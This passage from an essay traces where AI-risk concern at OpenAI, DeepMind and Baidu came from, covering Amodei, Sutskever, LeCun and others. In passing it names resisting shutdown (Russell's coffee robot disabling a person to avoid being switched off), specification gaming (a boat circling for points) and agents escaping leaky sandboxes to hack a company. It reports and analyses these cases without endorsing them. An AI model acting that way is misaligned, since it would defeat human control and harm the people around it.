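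Amodei also accepted more of MIRI's views than its list of disagreements suggests. One of Yudkowsky's standard examples was the paperclip maximiser, an extremely intelligent AI whose only goal is making paperclips. Amodei agreed that such a machine was logically possible, and even that in some mathematical sense most possible AIs were like it. He expected the whole field to concede this if someone explained it properly. So the dispute was about which kinds of AI people would build and how much warning they would get.

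Amodei and Karnofsky were more optimistic that people would respond to warnings. Amodei pointed out that NASA takes asteroids seriously, and recalled that DARPA, the American military's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Earlier in the conversation, Yudkowsky had sceptically described the theory that everyone will take AI seriously after a "watershed moment" when it looks imminent. Amodei said that he had offered that theory too. His prediction was about other people, but it also fits his own behaviour. By 2013 he agreed that a catastrophic AI was possible, and the smooth curves at Baidu may have been the visible progress he was waiting for.

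### Christiano and DeepMind

Paul Christiano's history is the hardest to explain with scaling trends. When Karnofsky asked at the meeting what "Paul" was doing, Muehlhauser replied that Christiano was extending a theory from a November 2012 MIRI workshop. The theory concerned an old result in logic, that a formal system can't define truth for its own statements. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky describes Christiano's idea as being that the obstacle comes from demanding infinite precision. A system that assigns probabilities to its statements might get around it. This work had nothing to do with neural networks, and the workshop took place only two months after AlexNet.

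Christiano was still a doctoral student at Berkeley in May 2015, when Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) recorded his advice on AI risk. He thought faster progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI, but that other effects offset this, including the help AI could give against other threats to humanity. He also believed a funder who cared about safety would probably reduce the risk by entering the field, even if some of its money sped AI up. Christiano, who had worked on AI risk before moving to machine learning, later joined OpenAI. In July 2017 he and Dario Amodei were its whole safety team, with a third member about to start, according to *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

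Steinhardt similarly connected the two communities. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had six authors, and three of them, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christiano, had either attended the 2013 meeting or been mentioned there as contributing to MIRI's research.

At DeepMind, too, worry about AGI predated the deep learning boom. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, says that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, a technology investor. Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and its chief scientist from the start, had been preoccupied with AGI and its risks for more than two decades when TIME profiled him in 2023. He used to raise the subject to see how people reacted, since many found it "completely bonkers".

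Legg already had short timelines too. At the end of 2011 he was forecasting human-level AGI with a mean date of 2028, unchanged from earlier years. AlexNet didn't exist yet, so neither his concern nor his date can have come from the trends that impressed Amodei. Other trends may still have influenced such ideas. Kurzweil had built his case on the long growth of computing power, and a reader in 2005 could learn from him to extrapolate from hardware well before anyone had a scaling curve for neural networks.

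### Altman, Musk and Bostrom's book

OpenAI's founders left some of the clearest evidence of having read AI-risk writing. In *Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, written in early 2015 before the lab existed, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic. He argued that an AI pursuing almost any goal could use resources that people need, and so might remove people without malice, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without ill will. He added his own observation, from his student days in Stanford's AI lab, that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted.

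Altman used technical evidence to discuss timing. He suggested asking when computers could simulate a brain with 100 trillion synapses and neurons that fire about five times a second, which amounts to roughly 500 trillion signals a second. He also said that neural networks had captioned photographs and learned video games better than he expected, and he was surprised that most people weren't impressed. He wouldn't choose between ten years and a hundred. In these posts, Altman based his fear on an argument about goals and resources and used recent progress only to discuss timing, which matches the ideas-first account.

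At the end, Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, including Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and "Dario Amodei (especially Dario)". Three of the five people from the 2013 meeting had therefore read drafts of the first major statement about AI risk by the future head of OpenAI. Amodei was still at Baidu, so the acknowledgement shows that he was taking part in discussions of AI safety before he moved to Google, where, according to Big Technology, his interest began.

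Goertzel lists Musk among the people Bostrom's book alarmed. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an explainer loosely based on the book, reports that Musk called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and gave $10 million to study the danger. Musk and Altman later became two of OpenAI's main donors. But neither was a deep learning researcher. Their reading helps explain why OpenAI talked about safety from the start and was willing to hire people to work on it, but it isn't evidence of what the lab's scientists believed.

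For some of those scientists, there is no evidence of exposure to AI-risk writing. Radford's work on GPT-1 finished convincing Amodei of the scaling view, but when Amodei describes that work, he doesn't mention Radford reading Yudkowsky or Bostrom, or worrying about AI at all. Without better evidence, Radford can't be counted in favor of either the ideas-first or the trend-first account. There is more evidence about Sutskever. His comparison between AGIs and people who build roads without consulting animals has the same structure as Altman's remark about bacteria, and he made it after co-founding a lab with Altman. But someone thinking about power and indifference could easily come up with it alone.

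### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Funding came after researchers had read the AI-risk writing. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread evenly over three years. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in response. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for more alignment research. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from his role and only some from what the money bought.

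Open Philanthropy explained why this grant was much larger than its others in the area. It thought work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a vast scale, arrived within 20 years. It thought OpenAI would probably then have far more influence than any organisation that studied risk without building AI. Open Philanthropy also wanted to make safety research more respectable and to give people careers in it.

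OpenAI at first emphasised distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might be dangerous. Open Philanthropy listed Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) among the sources for its grant page. This blog essay set OpenAI's plan against Bostrom's idea of a "hard takeoff". Openness makes most sense if the main worry is who controls AI, and less if an AI might go from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond any human within a month. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement with OpenAI.

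The page also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These unusually close ties between a funder and the people it funds complicate the claim that outside funders brought worry about AI into the lab. Open Philanthropy had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most important labs largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. The funder and the lab influenced each other, and Amodei helped shape what the funder believed about AI.

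### A question, an answer, or colleagues and money

"The ideas came first" can mean three things. AI-risk writing may have given researchers the question of how a very capable AI could go wrong. It may have given them MIRI's answer, that catastrophe is likely unless someone first solves extremely hard theoretical problems. Or the writing and the movement around it may have mattered mainly because they supplied colleagues and money.

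There is good evidence that the question of AI risk came from AI-risk writing and effective altruism. Christiano was working on it in 2012, Amodei was debating it in 2013, and Altman took it largely from a book. Amodei also had a source in speech recognition. He told Wiblin about systems trained on 10,000 hours of American speech that worked perfectly for Americans but did terribly with British or Indian accents, and gave no warning that they were failing. An engineer who had never heard of Yudkowsky could learn from this that neural networks fail silently and that self-driving cars will need better guarantees. The further idea that an AGI might fail in the same way, with much worse results, was already available to Amodei from his earlier reading and arguments. He said he deliberately looked for problems that affect both today's systems and far more powerful ones.

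Amodei never accepted MIRI's answer. In the same interview, he rejected the view that destruction by AGI is the default outcome, or that avoiding it requires "some incredibly hard math problem". But he saw no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity, and wanted to take this seriously as a tail risk, unlikely but terrible. He thought there was perhaps a more than 50% chance that the way to make AI safe would become clear as AGI got closer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the first smoke comes from a barbecue. He had known the AI safety community's work for some time, but found it too abstract to act on and full of assumptions that nobody discussed.

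Amodei's views did move towards Yudkowsky's on one point. In 2013 he found the idea of an AI that pursues smiling faces implausible. By 2017 he was describing a boat in a racing game that circled a lagoon collecting points and never finished the race, and he grouped this failure with the badly specified goals of "classical" AGI safety. He moved away from Yudkowsky on how AI would progress. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both used a diagram that places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a scale of intelligence, which suggests that an AI would pass quickly from one to the other. Amodei told Patel that models had turned out to reach human level at different times in different skills, which he wouldn't have expected ten years earlier. This surprised him because he had taken the theoretical picture seriously. He has also kept his distance from the culture of the small community that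 discusses radical AI futures, and complains in *Machines of Loving Grace* that it often does so in an excessively "sci-fi" tone.

Colleagues and funding are easy to document, but they explain less about how the concern began. Open Philanthropy's grant came more than a year after OpenAI was founded and eight months after Amodei joined, so it can't have caused worries that he and Altman had expressed earlier. Amodei's friendship with Karnofsky is a more plausible cause, since it had drawn him into arguments about MIRI by 2013. But both men were critics of MIRI, so people in effective altruism evidently didn't have to agree with Yudkowsky. The network also didn't turn OpenAI into a safety organisation. Amodei told Wiblin that most of the staff thought safety issues were worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could usefully work on them yet. Three or four of about 55 people were working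 on them.

Amodei also took years to act on these ideas. After his early reading of Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, he studied biology and gave to global health, and he changed fields only when AI began to work. He explained the change to Wiblin much as he had once explained his donation, by comparing how much good each option could do. Curing a disease helps people, but AI offered "a huge amount of leverage", both in what it could achieve and in the harm that safety work could prevent. For him, then, reading about the danger wasn't enough without evidence of progress. His case can't show whether the evidence would have been enough without the reading, because he had done the reading first.

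## Researchers who saw the same trends and were not alarmed

Other researchers' histories suggest, as Amodei's can't, that expecting powerful AI was not enough to make a researcher afraid of it. Many researchers watched these systems improve and expected them to keep improving but weren't afraid, including people who worked with Amodei at Baidu.

### What the field believed in 2016

The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is the survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo's victory.

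Grace and colleagues mainly asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. These forecasts were not robust. When some respondents were asked when machines could take over every occupation, which is logically nearly the same question, the 50% estimate rose to 122 years. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to surpass people in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. A third of respondents said they had thought little or very little about the matter.

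Most respondents had noticed that the field was speeding up. About two thirds said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and about a tenth said the first half. The median career was six years, so for a typical respondent the second half began around 2013, just after AlexNet.

They also took the possibility of disaster seriously, at least in their survey answers. If such machines arrived, the median respondent gave a 45% chance that the long-run effects on humanity would be good or extremely good, a 10% chance that they would be bad, and a 5% chance that they would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction. That 5% is higher than the roughly 3% that Müller thought was enough to motivate research.

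Some respondents also read an excerpt from an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. *Superintelligence Risk Project* (jefftk, 2017) quotes its central point, that a system told to optimise only some of the things people care about will often push the others to extreme values. Of those who answered, 70% said Russell had identified at least a moderately important problem. But 63% said working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and fewer than 9% said it was more valuable.

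Neither the trend-first nor the ideas-first account easily explains this result. These researchers had seen rapid progress, had just read a good short statement of the danger, and gave catastrophe a probability that most people would find shockingly high for a plane crash. Most still thought the work could wait, which was not unreasonable with the 50% date 45 years away.

A second survey was conducted in late 2019, after AlphaGo's successors and GPT-2 had appeared. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers then put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2060, almost exactly the same date as the group surveyed three years earlier. The results of those three years had, however, brought forward their forecasts for several nearer milestones. Amodei and Sutskever went further and inferred from progress on particular tasks that general ability was getting closer too.

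### One lab, several conclusions

Andrew Ng ran the Baidu lab where Amodei saw smooth scaling trends. In February 2015, three months after Amodei arrived, Ng gave the best-known dismissal of AI risk. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he allowed that either problem might become pressing in hundreds of years. He argued that nobody could work productively on AI risk yet.

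The interviewer then asked Ng to project current progress forward 40 years. He answered that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". Systems that translated between English and Chinese had by then been trained on nearly all the parallel text in the two languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that people must learn in a very different way.

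This was a good argument in 2015. If data were what mattered, a system with more of it than any human should have outperformed people. Someone with Sutskever's views could reply that the networks were still too small to make full use of their training data, and that parallel translations cover only a narrow part of the world's text. But nobody had yet shown that training larger networks on broader text would close the gap. Ng was right that machines learn from text less efficiently than people do, though they later translated well anyway.

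Later results from his own lab didn't change his mind. In December 2015, the month the lab published Deep Speech 2, he told a symposium that included LeCun and DeepMind's Shane Legg that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, according to the Future of Life Institute (2015). He returned to his Mars comparison in a talk reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), where he complained that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious issue of lost jobs. The danger he had in mind was a machine that becomes conscious and malevolent. Amodei's speech recogniser that failed on British and Indian accents was neither, so the two men were partly talking about different dangers.

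Greg Diamos, who had pressed the lab to hire Amodei, believed in the trends more strongly than Ng did. In an interview from about November 2023, Brave's *Building Your Own LLM*, he called the scaling laws a recipe that turns data into intelligence, and said that nothing researchers understood about them suggested that they would stop. He admitted that he hadn't always seen their implications. In 2018 a Baidu researcher happily told him that a language model had written a correct function for computing Fibonacci numbers, after six months of daily requests. Diamos's reaction was roughly that the researcher should come back when the model produced something useful. He later came to regard the episode as the emergence of a new ability.

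Diamos accepted the scaling view, but he told Brave that he was "pretty scared". Killer robots didn't frighten him, but he was "deathly afraid" that a few insiders with money and knowledge would corner the market on intelligence. He thought this would amount to a dictatorship however responsible they were, and compared it to handing someone the keys to nuclear weapons. Diamos was then selling software that helps companies train models on their own data, so his fear suited his business, though it may predate the business. In an interview with Connected Social Media, he describes computing as a superpower that everyone should have, and traces the idea to a childhood spent with a pile of old computers in a garage.

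Diamos's case shows that people who make the same forecast can choose opposite strategies. Someone who fears what an AI will do by itself may want careful people to build it first, but Diamos fears a small group controlling the best model, even if its members are careful.

Joel Hestness, the lead author of Baidu's 2017 paper on scaling, is the better example of a researcher who used the trend as a tool. In his September 2018 trade conference presentation, *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*, Hestness (2018) recommended a "virtuous recipe" of searching for a good network design, building large datasets and scaling computation. He has continued to work on scaling, and TWIML's *Joel Hestness* describes his work on compute-efficient scaling laws at the chip company Cerebras.

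Treating the curves this way is reasonable. A team can use a curve fitted to speech errors to estimate how much data to buy for a given improvement, even if intelligence turns out to need something else entirely. Amodei at first thought his finding was only about speech recognition. Hestness shows that a researcher could work with the trend without drawing the larger inference in public. A talk for engineers is unlikely to reveal the speaker's private fears, though, so his does not establish whether he drew that inference privately.

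### LeCun's objection to scaling

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. He is now the best-known opponent of the scaling view. He said on a podcast in 2025 that researchers will not reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs", the large language models behind chatbots (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

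His objection is that these models learn from text. In a 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said they lacked consistent memory, planning, reasoning, and models of the world learned from sensory input such as video. A world model in his sense predicts what the world will be like after an action. A system that has one can try out many actions internally and choose one that achieves its goal. People don't write down most of what they know about pushing a chair or crossing a road. Amodei had granted part of this in 2023, when he told Patel that models pick up some physical understanding from text but "certainly don't learn how to actually move around in the world", though he thought this might be easy to add.

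LeCun has since used harsher language but narrowed his claim. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". Six months later he told a meeting in Seoul that current AI only replays knowledge that people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Those are large exceptions, though his argument remains stronger for the physical world. In mathematics, the researchers surveyed in 2016 had given AI an even chance of routinely proving theorems worthy of top journals within about 43 years, and by 2026 AI systems were proving famous conjectures.

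LeCun is calm because of what he believes about the goals of powerful AI, not because he thinks AI will stay weak. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build systems that understand the world, and he expects that approach to achieve what language models can't. If powerful AI as such frightened him, he would have as much reason to worry about AMI's success as about OpenAI's.

### Sutton and Hinton

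The computer scientist Rich Sutton held something close to the scaling view and published no warning with it. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can absorb more computation eventually overtake programs built on researchers' own knowledge of a field. Adding such knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off. Deep search beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess, and Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. Statistical speech recognisers had already beaten programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only search and learning, the methods by which a machine can make its own discoveries.

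The essay appeared a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, and it doesn't mention danger. Sutton has since explained publicly why he isn't afraid, notably in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession". He expects AI to eventually replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, and thinks people should prepare for this rather than fear it.

This attitude is more defensible than it first sounds. If understanding and achievement make the future valuable, it's hard to say why they must belong to biological humans. Each generation already hands the world to another that it can't control. But parents pass on much of themselves to their children, and people alive when machines succeed humans might reasonably object. Evidence about networks therefore can't settle Sutton's disagreement with Amodei, because a researcher can accept every forecast in the scaling view and remain cheerful if they don't think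 losing control to a machine would be bad.

Geoffrey Hinton had committed his career to neural networks long before he supervised the work on AlexNet. For decades he expected them to succeed but was not known for warning about them. He began warning in public when he left Google in May 2023, saying he had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. By his own account, he had changed his estimate of the time remaining while his faith in the method stayed the same. Forlini (2026) writes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is now the only one of the three laureates who isn't deeply concerned.

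### What the worried researchers added

Many people expected powerful AI without alarm, so those who were alarmed must have believed something more. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017), a set of notes from a talk in July 2017, records what Amodei believed a year before GPT-1.

**Good values don't come with intelligence.** Amodei divided intelligence into predicting what will happen, acting on the predictions, and having complex goals to pursue. Researchers had concentrated on the first two because many hard problems, such as winning at Go, have goals that are easy to state. He feared that prediction and action would get far ahead of work on goals, so people would have little practice in specifying complicated goals when AGI arrived. He made a related point in 2023, when he said that a text predictor's job is facts and not values. His notes predate the GPT models, so he can't have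 got the basic idea from training them.

In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because both helped our primate ancestors. They pointed to orangutans, which are highly intelligent but live mostly alone and have little interest in dominating others. They also argued that AI lacks the survival instinct animals have, because that instinct came from natural selection, which AI never went through. In their view, intelligence helps achieve goals but doesn't supply them, so machines will serve whatever goals people set.

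Amodei could have accepted the article's premise, since both sides hold that intelligence does not determine a system's goals. They disagree about how hard it is to specify the right ones. Russell raised this difficulty when LeCun shared the article on Facebook. He imagined a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. If a person might switch it off first and the robot could disable them, its best plan would include disabling them, even if it had no instinct for survival or power. LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that they could add new safeguards when it misbehaved.

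Amodei had made nearly the same argument against Yudkowsky in 2013. By 2017 he was citing the boat race, a counterexample in which competent designers had accidentally set a crude goal. Small failures like this may have done more to change his mind on this question than any scaling curve.

The July 2017 notes also contain Amodei's clearest early statement of how scaling affects risk. He said the risk is much higher if AGI needs only extensions of existing methods "and a lot of scaling" than if it needs many new discoveries or far more computing power, which would give research on goals time to catch up. In this argument, scaling raises the risk by leaving less time to prepare, so it is a reason for alarm only to someone who already thinks there is something to prepare for.

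An anonymous researcher at one of the main industry labs agreed with much of the scaling view but gave the best reply to the alarm. In *Conversation with an AI Researcher*, jefftk (2017) reports that this person thought hardware and data almost entirely determined progress. With modern machines and data, the researchers of the 1950s would have reached the 2017 state of the art within ten or twenty years. AlphaGo looked like a leap only because a company had put far more engineers and hardware into Go than universities could. But if progress depends on hardware, there is little sense in trying to steer the field more than a few years ahead. As computers improve, many problems in a neglected area become easy, and researchers then move in and quickly bring it up to date. On this view, safety research will get done when it becomes practical, and it will take less effort then.

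Jefftk noticed that the disagreement came from different views of how many promising ideas researchers pursue. Amodei thought there were many more good directions than people to follow them, so what got explored depended heavily on what researchers happened to find interesting, and a neglected subject could stay neglected. The anonymous researcher assumed that somebody would pick up such a subject. After talking to both and to many others, jefftk leaned towards thinking that most of the technical work would be more efficient later, but he also believed that AGI was still a long way off. He considered the work far more important for anyone who thought AGI was close.

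Expecting gradual progress was another reason for patience. The median respondent in the 2016 survey gave only a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of overtaking them. In Seoul, LeCun also ruled out the sudden appearance of a superhuman AI, saying that progress comes gradually and in many separate fields.

Jefftk asked Amodei why safety needed altruists when companies already want their products to do what customers ask. Amodei replied that research on safety and transparency has some benefit in the short run but more in the long run, so companies will invest too little in it. Underinvestment is a milder concern than the fear that competition will lead labs to race each other and skip precautions. Diamos came closer to that fear in 2023, when he said that insiders had understood the prize and were "going for it hard".

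LeCun replies that bad engineering has ordinary remedies. 박 quotes him as saying that with proper standards AI is safer to develop than a jet. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, he told Forlini that they had done exactly what they were asked to do, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky and "horribly designed". He called such incidents totally preventable. He may be right, but someone worried about careless developers would also predict a preventable failure at one of the richest labs in the world. The incident doesn't show that competition was the cause.

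The two sides have moved further apart since 2020, though neither Amodei nor LeCun disputes that AI has improved enormously. In January 2026 Amodei warned of a "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would do civilisation-level damage without quick and sensible intervention, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That October LeCun called him "deluded" and said he had no concerns about human extinction.

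### Whose stories get told

Amodei has explained the origin of his beliefs on podcasts and to profile writers because he runs a company founded on them. Diamos appears in one of those profiles as a former colleague. Journalists don't ask for the story of a researcher who saw the Baidu curves, thought them useful and went on to improve a search engine, and that researcher has no company whose founding needs explaining. Anyone who reads only the accounts of people who founded or led AI labs will therefore find that researchers who saw the scaling results became worried, even if most people who saw them did not.

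The survey partly corrects for this, since its respondents didn't need to be famous. But it has its own selection problem, because four in five of the people contacted never answered. Grace and colleagues found that those who didn't reply had worked in the field longer (11.1 years against 8.6) and had been cited more. This probably matters little for the dates, since neither seniority nor citations predicted when respondents expected machines to overtake people. It could matter more for questions about what work is worthwhile.

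Jefftk interviewed some of the researchers whom profiles miss. Some thought advanced AI was overwhelmingly likely to go well, and others thought it was overwhelmingly likely to go badly. They even disagreed about how capable the systems of 2017 already were, so two researchers could interpret the same result differently. Many associated AI risk with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI, whose theoretical approach they thought couldn't make progress without testing on real systems. Reading about AI risk had given them a reason to dismiss it. Several would speak only anonymously. One worked through a draft with jefftk until it reflected their views accurately, then decided not to let him publish it in any form.

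## The case that short timelines served the labs' interests

The people who warned that dangerous AGI might come soon were often asking for money, staff or trust at the same time. On the interest-based account, short timelines and talk of danger took hold in the labs because they were useful to them.

Short timelines can serve the labs' interests even if everyone who holds them is sincere. A founder whose lab depends on rapid progress may find an encouraging graph more convincing than a professor would. Donors and investors also choose among founders, and someone who says AGI could arrive in ten years has a stronger case for funding than someone equally able who says fifty. After a few rounds of funding, people with short timelines will run most of the big labs.

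### What a lab gains from alarm

An important and urgent mission helps a lab hire. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that OpenAI's founders thought about this before they announced the lab. Musk told Altman in December 2015 that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. OpenAI had first offered its founding team salaries of $175,000 and some start-up shares, while one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. When Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing huge counteroffers, he raised everyone's pay, but he told Musk that the recruits weren't tempted, because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

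Forecasts of AGI also help labs raise money. They give investors hope of an enormous return and worried donors a reason to act now. Open Philanthropy's case for its grant to OpenAI rested partly on the chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Danger also gives a lab a respectable reason to withhold results, including ones its competitors would want.

The labs' largest gain from short timelines is a claim to control the technology. Altman made this argument in his first email to Musk about the project, in May 2015. He thought that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a nonprofit, whose staff would earn start-up-like rewards if it worked. A month later he suggested that five people, including himself and Musk,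 should decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious.

This argument leads people who are worried about a technology to build it themselves, which should make anyone suspicious. It could still be right, because if Google was going to build AGI and would handle it badly, a careful rival might have helped.

### Who makes the charge

The blogger Ben Hoffman, who took AI risk seriously, made an early version of this argument in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, published in April 2017, shortly after Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. He complained that donors had tried to pay for safety and ended up funding a competitor to DeepMind. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI and three other AI-risk organisations combined. Hoffman feared that OpenAI would also absorb the attention and talent that the safety problem needed, and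 would make a race more likely. In the comments he suggested that OpenAI might best be seen as a bid for the "Good Guys AI" brand, though he thought many people there were sincere, including his former housemate Christiano. A commenter replied that researchers had found MIRI easy to ignore and would listen more readily to a lab that also did excellent technical work.

The journalist Karen Hao made the best-known case. In a February 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, she reported that competition and the pressure to raise money had eroded OpenAI's founding ideals of openness and collaboration. Her 2025 book *Empire of AI* compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires, and AGI to the civilising mission those empires used to justify taking resources and labour.

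According to Big Technology, some of Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI saw his focus on safety as a way to control the whole company. It could have that effect, because whoever decides what is safe also has a say in what the company releases. In 2025 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, extended the complaint to the industry when he said Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". Huang had his own motive, because Amodei was calling for export controls on the chips that Nvidia sells.

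Amodei called this the most outrageous lie he had ever heard. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said he wanted a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safety practice and others feel pressure to copy it. His main example was Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. He said that after Anthropic published it, people inside other companies could argue to their own leaders for something similar. He also said that Anthropic gives away its research on looking inside models, even when it has commercial value. His warnings, he added, had set much richer companies and parts of the US government against him. These replies are about Anthropic in the 2020s, so they can't establish what he wanted at OpenAI.

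He has also made the interest-based argument himself, against a former employer. He told the interviewer that the company had a story about doing good that it "often used for recruiting", and that he came to see the story as insincere. The interviewer took him to mean OpenAI. When Big Technology asked OpenAI for a response, its spokesperson accused his current company of using safety for its own ends, saying that the benefits of AI shouldn't be reserved for people who claim that only they can build it safely.

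The dates count against the interest-based account as an explanation of where the concern began. Amodei was arguing about catastrophic AI in 2013, when he was a biophysicist with no lab to fund, and Legg was worried before DeepMind existed. The account better explains why such views flourished once there were labs to run, and OpenAI's own emails are the best evidence for testing it.

### Openness and recruitment

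On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, an unnamed correspondent emailed Musk to warn that publishing AI research openly wouldn't solve the safety problem and might make it worse. The email linked to the Slate Star Codex essay "Should AI Be Open?". Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered within the hour.

Sutskever accurately summarised the essay as arguing that, if there is a hard takeoff and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware to build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium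 term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

Big Technology's *After Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* took the email as evidence that openness had mostly been a recruiting tactic. OpenAI (2024) released the email that March to show that Musk had accepted a more closed lab. Its commentary quoted the sentence but ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment.

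The email undermines OpenAI's talk of openness more than its talk of danger. Sutskever gave recruitment as a reason to publish and safety as a reason to stop. If he had invented the danger to excuse secrecy, it's odd that he explained it at length to three colleagues who hadn't asked for an excuse. But one of them was Musk, a donor who cared about AI risk, so the audience wasn't neutral. Sutskever's reasoning came from an essay and didn't depend on any scaling result, which supports the ideas-first account.

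The founders didn't keep the plan entirely private. Before the launch, Altman had proposed bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016 a WIRED fact-checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer saying that this was best for now, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. His draft matched Sutskever's private email, except that it left out recruitment.

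### What AGI would cost

Musk wrote to his co-founders in February 2016 that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. A lab that wanted to profit from his fear could have agreed, but Sutskever disagreed. He wrote that nobody could build AI yet because researchers lacked key ideas, and that they were still doing "pretty badly with language". He considered large computer clusters well worth having, but less important than the talented people who produced ideas.

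Sutskever's email is hard to reconcile with the claim that the labs deliberately hyped short timelines for their own benefit. It is also a problem for the trend-first account, because it shows OpenAI's chief scientist telling his main donor, two months after he co-founded the lab, that ideas mattered more than compute.

By June 2017 he had changed his mind about compute, telling Musk in an update that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A large cluster had once been useful only for running many small experiments at the same time, he said, so a university could keep up with Google. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors on one experiment, making it 100 times bigger without making it much slower. OpenAI's Dota project already used more than 1,000 processor cores per experiment for a simplified two-player game, and the full five-on-five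 game would need experiments at least ten times as large. He asked for ten times as many GPUs within two months.

A longer email followed on 12 July under the subject line "The business of building AGI". OpenAI (2024) published it in December 2024 as part of its defence against Musk. Sutskever now thought that neural networks had been the right idea and had only needed modern hardware. He still listed several missing ideas, such as how to make a system curious, but he expected researchers to find them once they could run a large enough experiment in seven to ten days. He predicted that deep learning hardware would become ten times faster every year for four or five years. In as little as four years, an overnight experiment might have enough compute to produce AGI, given the right algorithm, and finding that algorithm would take another two to four years. On this schedule, AGI would arrive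 between 2023 and 2025.

After the forecast, he said OpenAI needed to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million plus running costs, and from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020. He also said it needed to secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He believed AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware.

Sutskever's forecasts give reason to suspect that short timelines were a sales pitch. He was writing to the lab's largest donor, and every forecast supported his request. Several were also badly wrong. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years and AI to be winning programming competitions consistently, but neither had happened by July 2020. He later told Patel that he may have only half believed the aggressive predictions he was making around 2015. But the Dota experiments did need more compute, and researchers who have been right before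 are often overconfident about their own field.

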